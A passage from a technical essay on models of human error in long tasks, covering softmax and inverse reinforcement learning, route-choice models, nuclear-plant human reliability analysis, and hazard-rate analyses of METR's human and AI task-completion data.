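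The improvement occurs because the modeled person is more careful early on. With j steps left, her chance of error is (k − 1) / (exp(βR) + j(k − 1)), which is 0.7% at the start of a 100-step corridor and 2% at the end. She is more careful at the start because staying on course preserves her later options, which in this model oddly include hundreds of chances to make an error.

### What happens after a mistake

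Suppose that a wrong action still loses the prize for good but no longer ends the task. The person continues until step n, choosing among four pointless actions at each step. Similarly, a technician who ruins a batch might spend the rest of the day moving glassware around instead of going home. She earns nothing either way, so the predictions are the same as before under both optimal and self-consistent values.

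Soft values do not. There are now kⁿ possible routes, and all but one of them fail, so

P(finish) = exp(βR) / (exp(βR) + kⁿ − 1)

In a 10-step corridor, the winning route still has a weight of 148, but there are more than a million failing routes. Her chance of finishing drops from 83% to about 0.014%, and at 20 steps it is about 1 in 7 billion. With nine steps left, she has 4⁹ ways to wander, and the entropy bonus for them is about 12.5, compared with 5 for the prize, so she barely distinguishes the right first action from the wrong ones.

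When mistakes lead to wandering, a small increase in βR no longer fixes the model, because the βR required grows linearly with the number of steps n instead of logarithmically. If mistakes end the task, the modeled human has even odds of finishing at βR = ln((k − 1)n), which is 5.7 for 100 steps and 8.0 for 1,000. If they lead to wandering, she needs a βR of about n ln k, which is 139 for 100 steps and 1,386 for 1,000.

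A penalty for wandering can reverse the prediction again. Suppose each wandering step after the initial mistake carries a penalty w. If βw = ln 4 (about 1.39), the penalty exactly offsets the growing number of routes, and the formula for fatal mistakes applies again. If βw = 2, early mistakes are penalised so heavily that her chance of finishing never falls below about 96%, however long the corridor. So the same person's chance of finishing ten steps is 0.014%, 83% or at least 96%, depending on how the modeller treats the time after she has failed. That is often an arbitrary decision about when a simulation stops, and it seems a poor basis for predicting whether she fails.

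The model can also fail to give any answer if the number of routes grows faster than cost reduces their weight. On the long straight line, the person has two actions at each step, so each extra step nearly doubles the number of routes, while its cost divides a route's weight by exp(βc). If βc is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the total weight of the routes is infinite, and soft values do not exist. With βc = 1 they do exist, and the model predicts that she steps forward 84% of the time and takes about 1.5n steps to arrive. Halving the length of each step, which made her slower under optimal values, cuts βc to 0.5, so soft values no longer exist.

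Ziebart and colleagues noted that this sum can diverge even when every state has a negative reward. The problem also arises in practice. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025) report in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* that the equations for a driver's values can have no valid solution for some preferences, so attempts to estimate those preferences fail.

### When outcomes depend on chance

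The cancellation in the proof relies on each action having one known result. If chance affects what happens next, the value of an action contains an average over the possible next states, but the record contains only the state that followed, so the two no longer cancel.

*Modeling Route Choice with Real-Time Information* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a driver must choose between two roads at a junction. The first road always takes two units of time. The second takes three units half the time, because of traffic, and two otherwise. If she makes a softmax choice at the junction after seeing the traffic, she takes the second road 38% of the time. If she instead makes a softmax choice before leaving home among complete rules for responding to traffic (a softmax over policies), she takes it 44% of the time.

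If the driver chooses at the junction, she responds to the full difference of one unit, but if she chooses before leaving, she halves that difference because it has only a 50% chance of arising. Yu and colleagues prove that the two models agree if the network is deterministic or if the driver always picks the best option. If the network is random and her choices are noisy, modellers have to decide whether she chooses before leaving or at the junction.

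In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues instead multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its chance events. This approximation keeps the distribution over paths tractable by assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, but it makes the modelled person too fond of gambles. If β = 1, for example, she might choose between a sure reward of 3 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. The gamble is worth 2.5 on average, but the average of e⁵ and e⁰ is about 75, while e³ is 20. The approximation therefore predicts that she gambles 79% of the time, whereas a softmax on the expected rewards gives 38%.

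Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this by averaging the soft values of the possible next states before taking the exponential, so she can't treat good luck as something she chose. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL. The method still uses the log-sum-exp formula for her later choices, so in a deterministic corridor it makes exactly the predictions derived above.

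### Too many routes

How a model counts routes can matter even when nobody fails. Suppose drivers have three equally good routes, and two of them share their first road. A trajectory-level softmax gives each route a third of the traffic. A per-step softmax on optimal values splits drivers equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

Ziebart and colleagues use this example to argue against the per-step model, because it gives equally good routes different probabilities and the split changes when the driver makes the return trip. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, use an almost identical example to argue the opposite. They consider the equal split unrealistic because the two overlapping routes are not truly distinct, and they prefer to give those routes a quarter each and the third route a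 half.

If the overlapping routes differ only in the last fifty metres, they are practically one route, and counting them twice gives that part of the map too much traffic. If they share only the first street, splitting traffic equally among the routes seems more reasonable. Neither softmax takes the amount of overlap into account. To address this, Fosgerau and colleagues added a *link size* term to their model, which adjusts the value of overlapping routes.

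Knies and colleagues instead correct the value of each junction. They borrow the idea from Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, which generalises the standard model to people who may dislike large menus. The correction subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of options:

V(s) = (1/β) [log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)) − κ log(number of actions in s)]

With κ = 0, this is the ordinary soft value, and the person always welcomes another option. With κ between 0 and 1, she welcomes it unless it is much worse than the average of her existing options. At κ = 1, she prefers to remove options that are worse than average, and above 1 she welcomes a new option only if it is sufficiently better than average. In the three-route example, κ = 1 halves the weight of both overlapping routes and produces the split that Knies and colleagues prefer. They estimated κ from GPS records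 of traffic and concluded that travellers show choice aversion.

In the corridor, though, the correction doesn't help. If mistakes lead to wandering, she faces four actions at every step whether she is on course or not. Every route carries the same total penalty, so it cancels and her chance of finishing ten steps stays at 0.014%. If mistakes end the task, failing early becomes more attractive because it spares her the later penalties. With κ = 1, her chance falls from 83% to the same 0.014%. Choice aversion removes the arbitrary difference between stopping and wandering, but it leaves both predictions very poor.

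Another remedy is to limit which routes the model allows. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) excludes any route that uses more than a set amount of a resource, such as the time before a delivery deadline or the charge in a car's battery. In one example, the ordinary model assigns 8% of the traffic to each of two three-hour routes. Under a limit of 2.5 hours, both get zero, and the traffic on the two remaining routes rises from 61% and 22% to 73% and 27%. The driver's options at a junction now depend on how much time she has already used, so the model has to include that time in the state. The model is still a softmax over complete routes, restricted to those within the limit. Oyama and Hato had earlier limited the number of roads in a route instead.

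Excluding long routes prevents infinite sums and keeps a model from predicting that drivers will go in circles, but excluding the wrong routes can badly distort the inferred preferences. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated drivers who dislike travel time, with a true coefficient of −2, on a network with 15 routes. When they fitted a model that considered only five routes, plus the one each driver had taken, the estimation failed to converge and returned a coefficient of +3.35, which would mean that drivers preferred longer trips. Recursive logit, which considered every route, gave −2.15. It also came close to the true value when the simulated drivers ignored the three worst routes.

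The data on real drivers are not evidence of how often people fail to complete a task. Ziebart and colleagues found that their trajectory model matched 79% of the distance in cab drivers' actual trips, against 77% for the per-step model with optimal values. However, they compared paths within a fixed class of reasonably good ones and discarded recorded trips that were too cyclic, and every trip in the comparison reached its destination. The result is modest evidence about how drivers choose between successful routes.

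In the corridor, restricting which routes are allowed can remove the fall. If a modeller allows at most two wasted steps, counting the mistake itself, the person can go wrong only in the last two steps. That leaves 15 failing routes, and her chance of finishing is 91% whether the corridor has 10 steps or 1,000. Length no longer matters because the modeller has assumed that early mistakes never happen.

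## Are a person's errors on successive steps independent?

A person's errors on successive steps are almost certainly not independent. A technician who was careful at step 10 will probably be careful at step 11, someone who misreads a label once is likely to misread it again, and people catch many of their own mistakes. In a long narrow task, each of these raises the person's chance of finishing above the softmax estimate. Tiredness lowers that chance, and the effect of errors that trigger further errors depends on the task.

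### Differences between people and between days

Suppose each person has a fixed chance p of getting a step right, but p varies between people. A person finishes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the share of the group that finishes is the average of pⁿ. When there is more than one step, this average is larger than the average p raised to the power n.

For two steps, the average of p² exceeds the square of the average p by the variance of p. For longer tasks, the average of pⁿ also exceeds the nth power of the average p, because pⁿ curves upwards as p rises. Extra care greatly raises very careful people's chance of finishing, while careless people's chance is already near zero and can't fall much further.

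The size of the effect depends on how p varies. One convenient assumption is a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, its mean is a / (a + b), and the average of pⁿ is a product of n factors:

E[pⁿ] = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

With a = 9.8 and b = 0.2, the mean is 0.98. These numbers, like those for the corridor, are illustrative, not measured.

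| Steps | Everyone has p = 0.98 | p varies, with mean 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 87% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002% | 39% |

In this group, about 43% of people err less than once in 1,000 steps, and about one in eight err more than once in 20. Softmax produces this large spread from fairly modest differences in βR. With four actions at each step, the first set of people have a βR above 8 and the second a βR below about 4.

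Each factor in the product is the chance of getting the next step right, given success so far. The hazard rate is therefore 0.2 / (10 + i) after i successful steps. It starts at 2%, and falls to 0.2% after 90 steps and 0.02% after 990. It falls because careless people tend to fail early, leaving a more careful group, even though no individual improves. On long tasks, doubling the length reduces the share who finish by only about 13%, whereas if everyone had the same p, it would square the share.

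The same calculation applies to one person who has good and bad days, as long as p stays constant during each attempt. The variation has to last for a while to help her finish. If p changed at random at every step, her chance of finishing 100 steps would drop back to 13%, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. If p changed every ten steps, her chance would be 23%.

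Variation in step difficulty has the opposite effect. If one step has a 50% chance of success and the other 99 are slightly easier than before, so that the average chance of success per step is still 0.98, everyone's chance of finishing falls from 13% to 11%.

A modeller can keep softmax and let β vary between people, or between one person's attempts, instead of fitting a single β to everyone. But if she already knows a particular person's β, multiplying their per-step success probabilities still gives an equally pessimistic estimate of their chance of completing the task.

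### Making the same mistake again

People also have specific weaknesses. Suppose the technician's 100 steps use ten skills, such as reading the measuring cylinder, and each skill comes up ten times. For each skill, there is a 2% chance that she has learned it wrongly, in which case she gets it wrong every time. Her chance of error at any given step is still 2%. But she finishes if she has learned all ten skills correctly, and the chance of that is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

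If errors didn't end the task, she would average two per 100 steps with either fresh noise or repeated mistakes. At least one error would occur in 87% of runs with fresh noise but only 18% with repeated mistakes, although those 18% would average about 11 errors each. When a single error ends the task, she therefore finishes much more often if her errors are concentrated in a few runs.

Retrying helps less when a person repeats the same mistakes. If a technician has a 13% chance of success on each attempt and her errors are independent across attempts, she has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in four. If she repeats her mistakes, failing the first time means she will fail every time, unless someone shows her how to read the cylinder.

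### How safety engineers link one error to the next

Human reliability analysts handle such links with a well-known method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. THERP grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s. The analyst draws a tree that branches at each task into correct and incorrect performance, then multiplies the probabilities along each path. Every probability after the first is conditional on what has already happened.

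Swain and Guttmann give an example in which an operator must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and the system works if either is open. The operator forgets to reopen a given valve once in 100 times. If the two errors were independent, he would forget both valves once in 10,000 times. But if he always forgets the second valve after forgetting the first, he forgets both once in 100 times. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the failure rate here, where failure requires two errors, but overestimates it in the corridor, where one error is enough.

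THERP has five levels of dependence. Let N be the chance of error on a step considered alone. The standard equations set the chance of error immediately after another error at N for zero dependence, (1 + 19N)/20 for low, (1 + 6N)/7 for moderate, (1 + N)/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, allow analysts to round the three middle levels to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 when N is 0.01 or less. Matching equations make an error less likely after a success. With N = 2% at every step of the corridor, they give the following results:

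| Dependence | Chance of error after an error | Chance of error after a success | Finishes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2% | 2% | 13% |
| Low | 6.9% | 1.9% | 15% |
| Moderate | 16% | 1.7% | 18% |
| High | 51% | 1.0% | 36% |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 98% |

The overall chance of error at each step is 2% in every row, so the only thing that changes is how the errors cluster.

The jump between the last two rows is very large. Swain and Guttmann say they put no level there because it would make little difference to the joint probability of error. That is reasonable for two valves, where going from high to complete dependence roughly doubles the chance of forgetting both. But over 100 steps where any error means failure, a person usually fails under high dependence and almost never fails under complete dependence. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticise the method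 on related grounds, arguing that its discrete levels don't consistently cover the range of dependence that probability theory allows.

THERP also attributes all the dependence to the step immediately before. Swain and Guttmann concede that this is "not entirely valid" but think the data are too uncertain to justify anything more refined. They may be right for short procedures. On a long one, the assumption implies that a technician who has completed 90 steps correctly is as likely to make an error on the next step as one who has completed only one. Her hazard rate is constant after the first step, so her completion probability still falls exponentially unless dependence is complete. In the Beta example, her hazard rate falls with each success, because each is further evidence that she is a careful person.

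Which level of dependence applies is largely a matter of judgment. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between actions that are close together in space or time, or that serve the same function. In an example from Bell and Swain, operators respond to a small leak of reactor coolant, and one operator must work on three levels of the plant. Interviews suggested that operators see the work on each level as a single task. Bell and Swain therefore treat forgetting any part of a level's work as forgetting all of it, so they count three chances of omission for this work, however many valves are involved.

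For the control room, the same analysis lists 27 possible errors, nine of which count towards system failure. Because the operators are under stress, Bell and Swain double the usual error probabilities for simple steps and multiply them by five for tasks such as monitoring a changing display. After they allow for a second operator, the nine chances of success multiply to 91.8%. Two of the nine errors, misreading a pressure chart and misreading a graph, make up about half of the chance of failure. A model with the same error rate at every step would give all nine errors equal shares.

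Swain and Guttmann say that their models and many of their numbers are hypotheses, which they based on experience, interviews, incident reports and data from other kinds of work. They did not get these figures by measuring operators in real emergencies. The method is good evidence that experienced analysts reject independence, but much weaker evidence of how strong the dependence is.

### Catching mistakes in time

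If a person makes an error with probability e and fails to catch it with probability r, her chance of an uncorrected error is er. Her chance of finishing n steps becomes

P(finish) = (1 − er)ⁿ

With e = 2%, someone who catches half of her errors finishes 100 steps 37% of the time, and someone who catches nine in ten finishes 82% of the time. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but much more slowly. If she catches no errors, she has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps, and catching nine in ten raises that to about 346.

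In THERP, a *recovery factor* is anything that allows such a correction. In Bell and Swain's example, an operator may forget to respond as the water level in a storage tank falls, but an alarm should remind him. They estimate that he misses the alarm 5% of the time, so the alarm reduces the chance of an uncorrected omission from about 1% to 0.05%. The whole procedure's chance of success rises only from 91.8% to 92.7%, because the alarm protects one of the nine steps.

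A second person can check every step, but the checker's errors may depend on the first person's. Suppose that one operator makes an error on 2% of steps and a colleague, checking independently, would miss 2% of those errors. Only 0.04% of steps would then contain an uncorrected error. Bell and Swain instead assume high dependence, because the colleague is busy giving instructions by telephone and mostly trusts the first operator. On that assumption the colleague misses 51% of the errors, which leaves an uncorrected error in about 1% of steps, 25 times as many as under independence.

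The technician has the same problem when she checks her own work. A second look will probably reveal a misreading caused by a slip of the hand, but if she always reads the cylinder from the wrong angle, she'll get the same wrong answer twice. People who repeat their mistakes are therefore worse at repairing them, so a modeller can't simply add the benefits of repetition and repair.

A correction also has to come in time. Swain and Guttmann consider a technician who tests a back-up generator every week and forgets to reconnect it once in 100 times. An inspector misses this one time in ten, so the generator stays disconnected after one test in 1,000. A further check four days later, which misses the problem only 5% of the time, reduces the share of time the generator is unavailable from 0.1% to about 0.06%. A check that late would be useless in the corridor, because the task would already be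 over.

Whether a modeller should include recovery depends on what the record contains. If the observer records only the finished result of each step, his record omits the mistakes that the technician caught and corrected. His estimate of her error rate then already accounts for recovery, and reducing it again would count the same corrections twice.

### What an error does to the next step

People may also behave differently after an error. Swain and Guttmann suggest that an error could set off an alarm that makes the operator more careful, cause extreme anxiety that leads to more errors, or make the next task harder. They note that in everyday experience, people often take extra precautions for a while after discovering a mistake. However, they limit their dependence equations to cases in which one error makes another more likely, because they think the opposite is relatively rare among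 cooperating staff at a nuclear plant.

In the corridor, a person's reaction to an error doesn't affect whether they finish, because the first error ends the task. It does matter in tasks that can continue after a single error. Suppose the technician ruins the batch only if she makes two errors in a row, and her overall error rate is 2%. If her errors are independent, she finishes 100 steps 96% of the time. Under high dependence, her chance of error is 51% after an error and 1% after a success, and she finishes only 60% of the time. If an error makes her more careful, reducing her chance of another to 0.5%, she finishes about 99% of the time.

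Clustered errors therefore help her if one error is fatal and harm her if failure takes two in a row. High dependence raised her chance of finishing from 13% to 36% in the first kind of task and lowered it from 96% to 60% in the second. A modeller who knows that a person's errors are correlated still has to look at the task to tell whether assuming independence overstates or understates the person's chance of finishing.

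Tiredness has a simpler effect. If the technician's chance of error rises steadily from 2% at the first step to 6% at the hundredth, she finishes 1.7% of the time, compared with 13% if it stays at 2%. An observer who estimated her error rate from the first few steps would greatly overestimate her chance of finishing.

Attention can also fade long before the person is exhausted. Swain and Guttmann describe operators who scan control room displays for problems that don't set off an alarm. The operators search most actively at the start of a shift. After that, fatigue and the expectation that nothing is wrong quickly reduce their chance of noticing a problem, until it levels off at a low value. Swain and Guttmann model this decline with an exponential curve, which they chose for convenience over functions that might fit more closely, so little should be inferred from its exact shape.

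Stress lowers the chance of finishing a task, but by less than would be predicted from the average error rate. Suppose a technician errs on 1% of steps when calm and 5% when stressed, and half of her attempts are stressful. Her average error rate is 3%, which over 100 independent steps would give her a 5% chance of finishing. But she finishes 37% of her calm attempts and 0.6% of her stressful ones, or 19% overall, which is about half the rate she would have if she were always calm.

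Tiredness raises each person's hazard rate, while the early failure of careless people lowers the hazard rate of the remaining group. If these effects balance, success rates by task length will look as though everyone had the same constant chance of error, even though each person's chance was rising.

### Applying softmax to a whole policy

Laidlaw and Dragan propose a model in which errors persist because the person makes her noisy choice only once. Instead of choosing among actions or sequences of actions, she chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every state, and then sticks to it. Their *Boltzmann policy distribution* gives each policy π a probability

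P(π) ∝ w(π) exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average, and w(π) is a starting weight that doesn't depend on the reward. The observer doesn't know which policy the person has chosen, but each action she takes is evidence about it. He updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, then predicts her next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible.

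Suppose the commuter who keeps taking route A has three equally good routes, so only the starting weights matter. Laidlaw and Dragan draw these weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options. A lower value of its parameter α means more consistent choices. With their preferred value of 0.2, the predicted chance of route A is 33% on the first day, 75% after she has taken it once and 91% after four times. With α = 1, it is still 33% on the first day but rises only to 50% after one trip and 71% after four. Ordinary softmax predicts 33% every day.

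When the routes differ in length, reward also affects the prediction, so the model initially favours the best route and changes its prediction as evidence accumulates. The observer does not have to conclude that she likes route A for its own sake.

In the corridor, this model makes the prediction for long tasks much worse. Suppose that every policy specifies one definite action in each state. With four actions and n steps, there are 4ⁿ policies, and only one of them wins the prize. If all have equal starting weight, her chance of finishing is the same as under the trajectory-level softmax when mistakes lead to wandering, which is 0.014% for ten steps at βR = 5. Including policies that choose at random doesn't help. Under the starting weights that Laidlaw and Dragan use, the average chance of finishing is 4⁻ⁿ before the softmax accounts for the reward, and the softmax can multiply that by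 at most exp(βR).

The model does better when the same decision comes up repeatedly, because the completion rate it predicts depends on the number of different decisions. If every step presents the same choice and the modeller treats them all as one state, there are only four definite policies, and the person finishes 98% of the time, however many steps there are. But if the state includes the step number, as it does for the technician, every step is a different decision, even when she is using the same skill. The starting weights treat each state separately, so the modeller has to decide in advance which steps count as the same.

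Laidlaw and Dragan set 1/β, which controls the amount of noise, to 0.1 because it was the largest value they found that did not reduce the simulated players' rewards to almost nothing. As in the corridor, one would expect more noise to lower rewards this sharply, since there are vastly more bad policies than good ones.

### Predicting people in a cooking game

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on human play in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Other researchers had recorded pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts, for about three minutes per game. At every moment, the models predicted a player's next action from the current state and, for models that could use it, the player's earlier behaviour in the same game.

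There are too many possible policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate varied policies that also earned a high reward. They simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network on the results to predict each action from the ones before it. Neither network was trained on human play. For comparison, they trained an imitation model on separate recordings of people and calculated two reward-based policies, one optimal and one following ordinary Boltzmann rationality.

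In all three kitchens, the optimal and Boltzmann (softmax) policies predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as the imitation model, which needed far more human data. It predicted best with α = 0.2, the setting that assumes more consistent players, which supports the idea that people repeat their choices. In several cases, a player returned to the same state and took the same inferior action each time. The policy distribution learned to predict that action, while the Boltzmann policy kept predicting a different one.

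But the comparison with random guessing makes ordinary softmax (Boltzmann rationality) look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay" (the player did nothing), so a model could score well by predicting inactivity. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, Boltzmann rationality did better, although the policy distribution and the imitation model still beat it. A version of their model with no information about the reward had seemed to rival the best models, but it predicted badly once the "stay" actions were removed.

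The inactivity is probably due in part to the length of a step. The game has nearly seven time steps per second, and people don't make seven separate decisions a second. A softmax model that treats each step as a new choice will therefore explain poorly why someone stands still, whether or not her errors are independent.

Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model of human behaviour to train an artificial partner, then paired the partners with a simulated player that imitated people. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with ordinary softmax in all three kitchens. Giving them a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference. Memory should have helped if consistency over time were the main reason for the improvement, although Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

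The experiment is good evidence that past actions help predict later ones, even within a three-minute game. It is much weaker evidence about completing long narrow tasks, because a mistake in Overcooked mostly wastes time. The researchers also gave the model the true reward, so they did not test whether the model would help an observer infer what a player wanted.

In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) lets β vary from state to state, so that a person can be reliable in some situations and error-prone in others. He planned to compare this model with both ordinary softmax and the policy distribution on Overcooked recordings from 88 people, but reports that he did not run those experiments. He had some preliminary success recovering the settings of artificial agents in a simple simulated world. The method needs records from several people who share the same goal, because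 one can't tell from a single person's record whether she chose badly in some state because she was error-prone there or because she cared less about the outcome.

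## Do people's success rates fall exponentially as tasks get longer?

If a person's risk of failing is constant and independent, as in the corridor under optimal values, and she finishes half of one-hour tasks, she should finish a quarter of two-hour tasks. Her hazard rate seems to drop as she works if her success rate falls more slowly than that, and to rise if it falls faster.

The most detailed human data on this question come from a study that set out to measure something else.

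### Professionals on software tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, wanted to know how long its test tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take from about a second to 30 hours. METR employees did the tasks that take less than a minute, and outside contractors did the rest. On average, the participants had about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

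The employees succeeded in 95% of their attempts, although the researchers had dropped any short task that more than one person failed. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. (An appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same number of successes, which would make it 62%.)

METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. This gave them a reason to guess quickly or give up on a hard task, because they could expect to earn more on the next one. Kwa and colleagues counted these attempts as failures. They also counted failures by people who lacked the right expertise or who stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. By this count, people had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low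 and would have expected one closer to eight hours.

Very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake heavily, partly because human data on such tasks would have been more expensive to collect. A programmer who introduces a bug, for example, can usually find and fix it. The results are therefore much better evidence about tasks that allow recovery than about tasks that don't.

### Slower than a constant risk predicts

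In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford noticed that people's success on METR's tasks falls more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks.

With a constant hazard rate, the success rate halves with every additional 1.5 hours, so it should be 25% at 3 hours, 6.25% at 6 hours and about 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's text mistakenly gives 12.5% at 6 hours and 6.25% at 12, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of squaring it. The correct figures greatly strengthen his observation that people did better than a constant hazard rate predicts. At 12 hours, they did over 50 times as well, rather than about three times.

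Some of this may be due to how METR defined success. On seven of the eight-hour tasks, people tried to score as high as possible, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Roughly half of the people will pass such a test however hard it is. If METR's graph of human success includes these attempts, they will have raised the curve for long tasks.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, has a standard curve for hazard rates that change over time. This is the *Weibull curve*. If h is the task length at which people succeed half the time, the chance of success on a task of length t is

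S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^g)

The number g is called the shape. When g is 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential with a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate falls over time if g is below 1 and rises if g is above 1.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in early 2026 and estimated a shape of about 0.37 for people. At 12 hours, t/h is 8, so the predicted success rate is 2^(−8^0.37), or about 22%. This matches the rate Ord had read off METR's graph, so the curve describes the data reasonably well, but the match isn't an independent test because both figures come from METR's human attempts.

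If this curve described what happens during a task, the hazard rate would drop by about 35% with each doubling of the time spent on it. Someone who had got through the first 1.5 hours of a 12-hour task would have a 45% chance of finishing, compared with less than 1% if the hazard rate were constant.

Hamilton's estimates of the shape for AI systems cluster around 0.6. Ord concludes that if an AI system and a person had the same 50% length, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. For example, if both had a 50% length of 1.5 hours, an AI system with a shape of 0.6 would succeed at 9% of 12-hour tasks and a person at 22%.

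Other curves fit about as well. METR uses a *log-logistic* curve, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), which Hamilton found fitted the data slightly better overall. With b = 0.6, it also gives people a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours and 22% at 12 hours. But at 100 hours it gives 7%, while the Weibull curve gives 4%. People's success rate on METR's tasks clearly falls more slowly than an exponential, but we can't tell from the data how it changes for tasks longer than those METR tested.

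### Easy tasks and hard tasks

METR's curve plots people's success rates on separate tasks of different lengths. It doesn't record when a person fails within a task, so its slow fall doesn't show that her hazard rate drops as she works.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, sets out this objection in detail. Reading a hazard rate off such a curve requires assuming that a 90-minute task carries the same risk as the first 90 minutes of a 12-hour task, which Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*. This is hard to believe for METR's tasks. One of the shortest is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and that doesn't resemble the first few seconds of one of the longest, which is to make a piece of financial software run 30 times faster.

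Even if the prefix assumption holds, differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks at each length are easy and half are hard. A person's chance of success halves every 10 hours on easy tasks and every 27 minutes on hard ones. The last column of this table shows her average success rate.

| Task length | One constant hazard rate | Weibull curve, shape 0.37 | Half easy tasks, half hard |
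|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 70% | 83% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 41% | 41% |
| 6 hours | 6.3% | 31% | 33% |
| 12 hours | 0.4% | 22% | 22% |

From 1.5 hours upwards, the mixture is almost indistinguishable from the Weibull curve, even though each hazard rate in the mixture is constant. Most of the successes at 12 hours come from the easy tasks, because almost nobody finishes a hard task of that length. The two columns differ at 15 minutes, but adding some even harder tasks to the mixture would bring them closer.

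Zhao shows that a mixture with enough levels of difficulty can exactly match any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. More generally, if success across tasks follows a curve with shape 0.37, the hazard rate within each task could have any shape of 0.37 or above. It could rise, stay constant or fall, as long as it falls no more steeply than in the overall curve. METR could not tell which from the overall curve alone, however precisely it measured that curve.

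These results follow from older work in demography and survival analysis. They assume that a task's difficulty multiplies its hazard rate by the same amount throughout the task, and that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty.

The differences between tasks need to be large. In the table, the hazard rate on a hard task is about 22 times the rate on an easy one. That seems plausible for METR's contractors, who sometimes lacked the expertise a task required. In a separate comparison, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Knowing the software can evidently make a task much easier, and it also changes which tasks count as long.

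Ord pointed out in 2025 that differences in skill between people have the same effect as differences between tasks. METR's human data contain both, and they also combine results from employees on the shortest tasks with results from contractors on the others. At least some of the apparent fall in the hazard rate very likely comes from this mixing.

### Attempting the same task twice

Zhao proposes separating the two explanations by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two attempts at one task will usually have the same result. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of the other.

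Suppose a person attempts a 1.5-hour task twice, and the two attempts are independent given the task's difficulty. If the hazard rate is constant, the two attempts carry the same total risk as one attempt at a 3-hour task of the same difficulty. Her chance of succeeding both times, averaged over all the tasks, should therefore equal her chance of finishing a 3-hour task once. On the Weibull curve for people, that chance is 41%.

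If the hazard rate rises within each task, the second half of a 3-hour task is riskier than the first. Two short attempts are then safer than one attempt of twice the length. If the hazard rate falls, two short attempts are riskier, because she goes through the dangerous early part twice. In general, when g is the shape within each task,

P(both attempts succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/g) × t)

where S is still the curve across all tasks. If the fall occurs entirely within tasks, g is 0.37 and she succeeds twice in 25% of cases. If her hazard rate rises in direct proportion to time, g is 2 and the figure is 45%. An experiment could therefore detect a steep fall within tasks fairly easily. Distinguishing a constant hazard rate from a rising one is harder, and with only 1.5-hour tasks it would take about 400 of them.

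Zhao applies this test only to AI systems. In METR's data, no system showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate within tasks. For five of the strongest, one set of results suggested the hazard rate was not falling, but this relied on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. These results undermine Ord's comparison between people and AI systems, because his figures for both come from curves across tasks.

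The test would be harder to run on people. An AI system can start a task again with no memory of its first attempt, but a programmer who has already fixed a bug will remember how she did it. Several people attempted most of METR's tasks, so a researcher could instead compare pairs of people on the same task. How often their results matched would show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. But differences in skill between people would still look like a falling hazard rate. To remove both effects, each person would have to attempt several versions of the same task that were equally hard but different enough that she couldn't reuse her answer.

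### Failing and giving up

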